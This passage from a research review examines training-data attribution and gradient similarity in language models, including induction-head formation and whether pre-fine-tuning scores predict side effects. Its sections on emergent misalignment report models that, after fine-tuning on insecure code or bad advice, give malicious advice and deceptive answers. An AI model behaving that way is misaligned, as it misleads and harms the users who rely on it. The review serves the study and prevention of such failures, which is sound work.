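where *a* is the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the head's weights, *g* is the gradient of the probe with respect to the same weights, and *H* is the curvature for those weights, estimated with EK-FAC. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight in training should make the head better at its function.

The probe for an induction head uses sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. At each repeated token, it measures how much the head directly raises the score of the token that followed it last time. Previous-token heads supply induction heads with information about the preceding token, and the probe for them is the average attention they give to that token. Because the tokens are random, a head can't do well on either probe by using information about particular words.

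The choice of checkpoint still matters. In a simplified case, Chen and colleagues measure a head's function by the logarithm of its attention to the right token. If the head gives a share α of its attention to the right token and the rest to one other token, the gradient is proportional to 1 − α. When α rises from 0.2 to 0.98, this factor falls from 0.8 to 0.02, so the finished head's gradient is 40 times smaller. The probe they use for induction heads doesn't level off in this way, but the training samples' own gradients still shrink as the model learns to predict them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues scored only samples from the period when the head was forming.

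Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, saving checkpoints often enough to see the heads emerge. In the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 for one induction head and selected the top 100,000. They then trained the model again, either ignoring the gradients of those samples or inserting extra copies of them. They say they removed or repeated at most 10% of samples, although their repetition settings for the largest model amount to 12% of the samples scored.

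Removing the selected samples slowed or weakened the formation of the head, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference. The results held for both kinds of head and all four model sizes. They are much stronger evidence than a coherent list of top documents, because changing the training data changed the targeted component.

But the selected samples affected the speed of formation more than the outcome. With continued training, the heads in the reduced and enriched runs reached similar final scores. In another test, the induction score still rose noticeably when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the period. Many texts evidently contribute to an induction head, some more efficiently than others, so it doesn't depend on a small set of special documents.

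The most efficient texts were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX source, program code, database rows and nonsense strings that repeated the same few letters. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract such patterns and write programs to generate artificial examples. Adding these examples raised induction scores by 10–16% at the end of the training interval. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model raised it only to 0.521.

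In the smallest model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their most influential samples but overlapped much less with other heads. Removing or repeating the samples selected for one induction head also changed the strength of others. Gradients restricted to one head can thus be used to find data that affects a kind of mechanism, not just one set of weights. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head lost its induction behaviour during an intervention and other heads seemed to take over, so the mechanism can move even when the head was well chosen.

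In-context learning improved when the induction heads formed faster and worsened when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors may be involved. For example, the repetitive data could have strengthened other components that use earlier context. They inspected the highest-ranked samples for the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models.

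These results concern how a component forms during pretraining. The experiments compared pretraining samples with an artificial probe at checkpoints where the induction head was still developing, and they included no fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could rely heavily on the head without changing it, so the results don't test whether fine-tuned models reuse it.

### Data that strengthens an internal concept

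*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change to the influence function, replacing the test loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Kowal and colleagues estimate how much each fine-tuning example raises the activity along such a direction. They expect accidental matches in wording to affect this score less, because it no longer depends on the exact tokens of a test answer. Their method compares fine-tuning data with a concept, not with pretraining data.

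They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Half of each of the four datasets was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked the examples by influence, retrained without the highest-ranked examples, and had another language model score the results for traits such as "evil".

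Attribution to the concept separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the 10–20% of examples with the highest attribution scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the model trained on the selected subset had an "evil" score roughly ten times as high as the score of about 1% from training on the full dataset.

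Methods that need much less compute often did nearly as well. One ignores the curvature and the way parameter changes affect activity, and compares the concept direction with the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activity. The simplest uses no gradients and measures how strongly a training example activates the concept. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have little apparent connection to evil, but it gave the best results on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of conversations it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, 67, with an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

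These results show that internal structure can be a better target for attribution than the text of an answer, but they are weaker evidence about shared components. Many different heads and neurons can increase activity along the same direction, so two examples may both strengthen a concept without changing any of the same weights. Kowal and colleagues also tested their rankings by changing the fine-tuning data rather than by disabling parts of the model.

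### How specific are shared components?

Even if interventions confirm that two tasks depend on the same components, this may reveal little about either task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they estimated which 10% of the model's parts contributed most to the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. They did this separately for attention heads and whole neuron blocks, and for individual neurons.

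When circuits were made of heads and blocks, 88.6% of the parts important to a typical example were in the task's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks, since switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off other tasks' circuits. With a different method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But they were inconsistent, since only 3.9% of the neurons important to a typical example were in the task's circuit.

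Li and Subramani examined the overlap in Llama-3.2-3B, where all six circuits had 17 components in common. Fourteen were neuron blocks, and three were attention heads that seemed to have general functions. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Two tasks can share such components without using the same algorithm, because nearly everything the model does may require them or because a block may contain separate neurons for each task.

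To tell the two readings apart, the ablation test proposed at the start compared the components behind some pretraining documents with random ones. This finding suggests a problem with that test. If the components are whole heads and blocks, those behind unrelated documents might also matter more than random ones. A fairer test would disable those components too, and it would support reuse of something particular only if the matched documents' components mattered more. The 72 heads for tracking boxes passed a comparison with random heads, but another task's circuit would be a harder control.

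A model may also use different mechanisms for examples of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks by changing their wording, difficulty or subject, and looked for a separate circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for finding the first object in a list of boxes recovered 93% of the model's performance on that variant, but only 27% when the question concerned the eighth object. A symmetric score such as the cosine can't represent the one-way relationship in most of these pairs.

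Averaging over a dataset can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes, the usual method returned a single circuit that worked well for both, although the circuit found for each task alone failed on the other. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from the two separate circuits, so it seems to have been a combination of them rather than a common mechanism. An average gradient over a varied fine-tuning set could mislead for the same reason.

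To solve this, they grouped the examples before looking for circuits. This resembles gradient clustering, with two differences. They described each example by how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, instead of by how training would change the parameters. They also tested the groups by finding a circuit for each one and measuring how well it worked on held-out examples with the rest of the model disabled. As a control, they repeated this with random groups.

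When the data mixed different tasks, every group contained examples of only one task, and the circuits mostly worked for that task alone. The results within a single task were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction, clustering separated the variants, but the circuits showed a clear division in only four pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random.

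## Can a score taken before fine-tuning foresee what fine-tuning does?

To anticipate side effects, a developer has to compute gradient similarity before fine-tuning starts. That score applies to the whole run only if the gradients it is computed from change little during training.

### The linear regime

The exact condition concerns the gradients of the model's output, not those of its loss. Consider a model with a single output *f*, such as the score it gives to the answer "yes". An example's loss gradient is its error χ, the derivative of the loss with respect to *f*, multiplied by the gradient of *f*. A small training step on example A therefore changes the output for example B by

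change in *f*(B) ≈ −η χ *K*(A, B), where *K*(A, B) = ∇*f*(A) · ∇*f*(B)

The function *K* is the neural tangent kernel. If the output gradients stay the same during training, so does *K*, and one can calculate the result of the whole run in advance from the starting kernel and errors. Researchers call this the linear regime because the model behaves like its linear approximation around the pretrained parameters. Fine-tuning in this regime only changes how strongly the model uses features it already had. That fits the reuse reading, but *K* sums contributions from all the parameters, so it doesn't show which components supply the features.

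The cosine between two loss gradients can change sign during training, even in a linear model. Take two examples whose output gradients are fixed at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Both outputs start at 0, their targets are 1 and 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. Both outputs are below their targets, so the loss gradients have a cosine of 0.8. Training on the first example until its output reaches 0.9 raises the second output to 0.72. The first output is still below its target but the second is now above its own, so the cosine is −0.8, although *K* has not changed. The second loss is still lower than at the start (0.024 instead of 0.125), but further training on the first example will raise it.

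### Does fine-tuning stay linear?

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) looked for linear behaviour in RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in hidden words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per answer and applied three criteria. A classifier built from the starting kernel had to reach 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linear approximation had to capture at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to be below 2. Eight tasks met all three consistently. The researchers chose these thresholds by hand, and the last is lenient because it lets kernel entries change by more than their original size.

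The wording of the task affected how closely the kernel classifier matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues prove that very wide models fine-tune linearly if a prompt turns the task into one that pretraining has already almost solved. With 16 examples per answer, the kernel classifier scored 88.3% on film reviews, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it scored 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. The learning rate also affected whether fine-tuning was linear. The kernel classified news topics well, but the best fine-tuning runs with the Adam optimiser used a larger learning rate and were not linear.

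Figures for newer models are higher. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed the kernel for 100 financial texts before fine-tuning and after each of ten passes through the data, using four models, including Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The cosine similarity between the starting kernel and the later ones was mostly above 0.99, and at least 0.985 when all the parameters were trained.

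However, a high cosine between whole kernels can hide large changes in particular relationships. If a kernel's entries average 1 and vary around that by 0.05, training could replace all of that variation with unrelated variation, and the cosine would still be above 0.997. Under a theorem proved by Wang and colleagues, a cosine of 0.99 also allows an error at each moment of up to about 14% of the largest change the starting kernel could produce.

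Fine-tuning isn't automatically linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty that pulls RoBERTa-base back towards its pretrained parameters. On film reviews, the distance between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation was 2.79 without the penalty and 1.71 with the strongest one, which reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties did not help, and the smallest increased the distance to 3.40. The type of training may matter too, since *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

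Loss gradients, which most similarity scores use, also depend on the model's errors, and these change as it learns. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracks the gradients of held-out examples while Llama-2-7B trains on 10,000 instructions. The gradients' directions can change substantially in the early steps but then settle quickly. This is consistent with LESS's poor results without a warm-up, and it means that a score taken before fine-tuning is computed just before the gradients change fastest. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) compares influence rankings from checkpoints 40 to 240 steps apart and finds that most of the changes occur at the top of the ranking, among the examples a developer would select.

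### Insecure code and harmful answers

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for a score meant to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because the training data and the side effect have so little in common. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and the models gave malicious advice and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

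Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could be used to link the code to the harmful answers. They used two models fine-tuned on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked each model questions unrelated to code and kept the answers that another language model judged clearly misaligned. Then, without using any pretraining data, they scored each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by its average gradient similarity to these harmful answers.

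They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. If two insecure examples score 0.5 and 0.3 and two secure ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means secure examples tend to score higher. The table also includes tests in which the harmful answers came from the other model.

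| Model used for gradients | Source of harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Scores taken before fine-tuning were of little use for predicting the problem. Mistral's AUC of 0.431 probably reflects a real but slight tendency for secure code to align better with the harmful answers, since with 6,000 examples on each side, random variation among the examples would shift an AUC by only about 0.005. Smaller Qwen models that had not trained on insecure code did no better than 0.590. The test also made prediction easier than it would be in practice, because the harmful answers came from the fine-tuned models. A developer working before fine-tuning would have had to guess what such answers might look like.

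After fine-tuning, the link between insecure code and harmful answers was strong in Mistral but weak in Qwen, and it depended on the model as well as the texts. In the Mistral model, the link was almost as strong for Qwen's harmful answers as for Mistral's own. The Qwen model ranked secure code above insecure code about three-quarters of the time when the answers came from Mistral.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against comparing the values of influence scores across checkpoints, since each checkpoint's scores describe a different local problem. AUC avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores within a checkpoint. However, the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, so part of the higher AUC may come from the models' familiarity with the insecure examples. Scoring insecure examples that the models had never seen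 would help show how much of the increase comes from familiarity.

### Filtering data in advance

Reddy and colleagues had more success with a score taken before fine-tuning when the harm was more closely related to the data. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had not been made misaligned, to compare the gradients of examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning collection with those of 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which one standard attack got each model to comply with a harmful request.

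| Model trained | All data | Filtered by a language model's safety rating | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48 | 46 | 41 |

The models mostly kept their abilities, so the filter did not simply remove useful training. But more filtering wasn't always better. For the Llama model, using gradients to remove 40% of the data brought the success rate back up to 39%.

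Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general misconduct is more indirect than the one they used for filtering, and so depends more on the particular model and its state. The removed examples support this to some extent. They were more often simple coding tasks or other direct requests with direct answers, which may strengthen a habit of immediate compliance. Giving an unsafe response usually also means complying with a request, so the removed examples and unsafe responses may have similar gradients even in a model that is not misaligned. The researchers stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Similar answer formats could also contribute.

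The AUC measures only how well the score identifies insecure code, while the filtering experiment tests whether removing the high-scoring data changes the model.

### Which bad examples do the damage?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that a training example's category does not always predict its influence. They fine-tuned an instruction-trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions. At the final checkpoint, they compared each training example's gradient with a gradient that contrasts the model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. They then retrained the model on different parts of the data, with 12 runs for each part.

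Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. When models were trained on only a tenth of the data, the highest-scoring tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it. Plain gradient cosines worked nearly as well as scores with an EK-FAC curvature correction.

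In a mixture of good and bad advice, a standard safety classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with the classifier. A score can therefore be worse at recognising bad examples but no worse at finding the ones that affect misalignment. However, some of the difference between examples is in how well they teach the narrow task, since training on the 20% with the lowest scores also reduced bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

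These scores explain misalignment after it has happened, because the researchers needed the misaligned model and its answers to compute them. The same is true of the concept-based scores that Kowal and colleagues tested on similar data. A developer could try to forecast misalignment by fine-tuning one model and using its scores to filter the data for another, but the results of Paulo and colleagues suggest that this would lose much of the benefit. Scores from two runs of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75–0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3–0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. Filtering with another model's scores still had an effect, but generally a smaller one.

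### The same code for different reasons

A useful forecast would have to distinguish ordinary insecure code from insecure code that users request for teaching. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared datasets of each kind in the instruction-tuned Qwen model before any training on insecure code. The datasets differed only in the users' requests, not in the assistant's answers. For the final attention layer's output weights, gradients from the same dataset tended to align, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. Giordani concludes that the two kinds of request would push the model in different and possibly opposing directions.

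The gradients distinguish the datasets before fine-tuning, but their apparent opposition may come from the calculation, which subtracts the mean of all the gradients. If one dataset's gradients are (10, 1) and the other's are (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98 and a training step on either dataset lowers the loss on both. Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The difference could also reflect the wording of the requests, since the layer's activations depend on that wording. Because this experiment did not compare either dataset with harmful answers, no one could tell from these gradients alone which dataset would cause trouble.

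### Why bad behaviour might spread

Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the effects of safety training and lets older behaviour return. In one example, the pretrained model and the misaligned model gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. In the later layers, the misaligned model's activations also moved back towards the pretrained model's. If this is right, the harmful behaviour comes largely from pretraining, and fine-tuning makes it available again.

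Another explanation is that training produces general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject. According to Reddy and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the general solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining data than the narrow one. The last point connects fine-tuning with pretraining, because a change that strongly affects how a model predicts ordinary text probably acts on something the model already uses widely.

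Fine-tuning could favor a general change over a narrow one because the general change reduces the loss more efficiently. Suppose both changes reduce the loss on insecure code, with a slope of 2 for the general change and 1 for the narrow one. A gradient step moves the parameters twice as far in the general direction, and each unit of that movement reduces the loss by twice as much, so the general change accounts for 80% of the improvement. This can happen even if nothing in the training data rewards harmful answers on other subjects.

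In an artificial setting, pretraining data can affect how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic tasks, each with two variants of the correct behaviour. Eight steps of fine-tuning then taught them the unwanted variant on one task in one domain. The researchers measured how much the variant spread to other domains relative to how well the model had learned it in the domain where it was taught. As the share of that variant in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 for a hard task but stayed at about 0.27–0.31 for an easy one.

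A forecast can also use a model's internal activity instead of gradients. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that this activity, recorded on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned the model's answers to them would be afterwards. Such a forecast can identify the questions most likely to get misaligned answers, but it can't identify which training examples to remove, because it doesn't use information about individual examples.

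### Training can create alignment

The relationship between two kinds of text can change while a model trains. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) finds that the influence between different kinds of token changes in size and sign over training. Influence related to repeated patterns peaks when the induction circuit forms, and the influence between opening and closing brackets changes sign as the model learns to pair them.

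Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case in fine-tuning in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They taught Pythia-2.8B definitions that link invented names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The training data also included questions and answers about the names, which always agreed with the definitions under one tag and always contradicted those under the other. When the researchers then trained the model on new definitions, it made more use of those with the reliable tag, although this second stage included no questions that could reward it for doing so.

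During the first stage, they also compared the gradients of new definitions with those of matching questions and answers. The model had not trained on any of these texts. The gradients became more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one, even though all the new definitions were true. Because the tags were random strings, pretraining gave the model no reason to treat them differently, so a score taken before the first stage could not have revealed this difference.

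One possible cause is that training on small batches itself favours aligned gradients. After a step on batch A, the gradient of batch B is no longer *b* but approximately *b* − η*H*ᴮ*a*, where *H*ᴮ is the curvature of B's loss. The two steps together therefore move the parameters by

−η(*a* + *b*) + η²*H*ᴮ*a*

In the opposite order, the last term is η²*H*ᴬ*b*. The average over both orders is

−η(*a* + *b*) + ½ η² ∇(*a* · *b*)

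since the gradient of *a* · *b* is *H*ᴬ*b* + *H*ᴮ*a*. The second term moves the parameters towards a larger dot product between the two gradients. One combined step of −η(*a* + *b*) has no such term.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model's preference for the reliable tag weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost all the data, as this explanation predicts. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else the researchers measured, so they leave the cause open. A similar process might explain why the alignment between insecure code and harmful answers rose so much in Mistral, but Reddy and colleagues compared only the models before and after fine-tuning. Measuring the alignment at checkpoints during fine-tuning would show whether it appears before the harmful answers do, early enough for a developer to stop the run.
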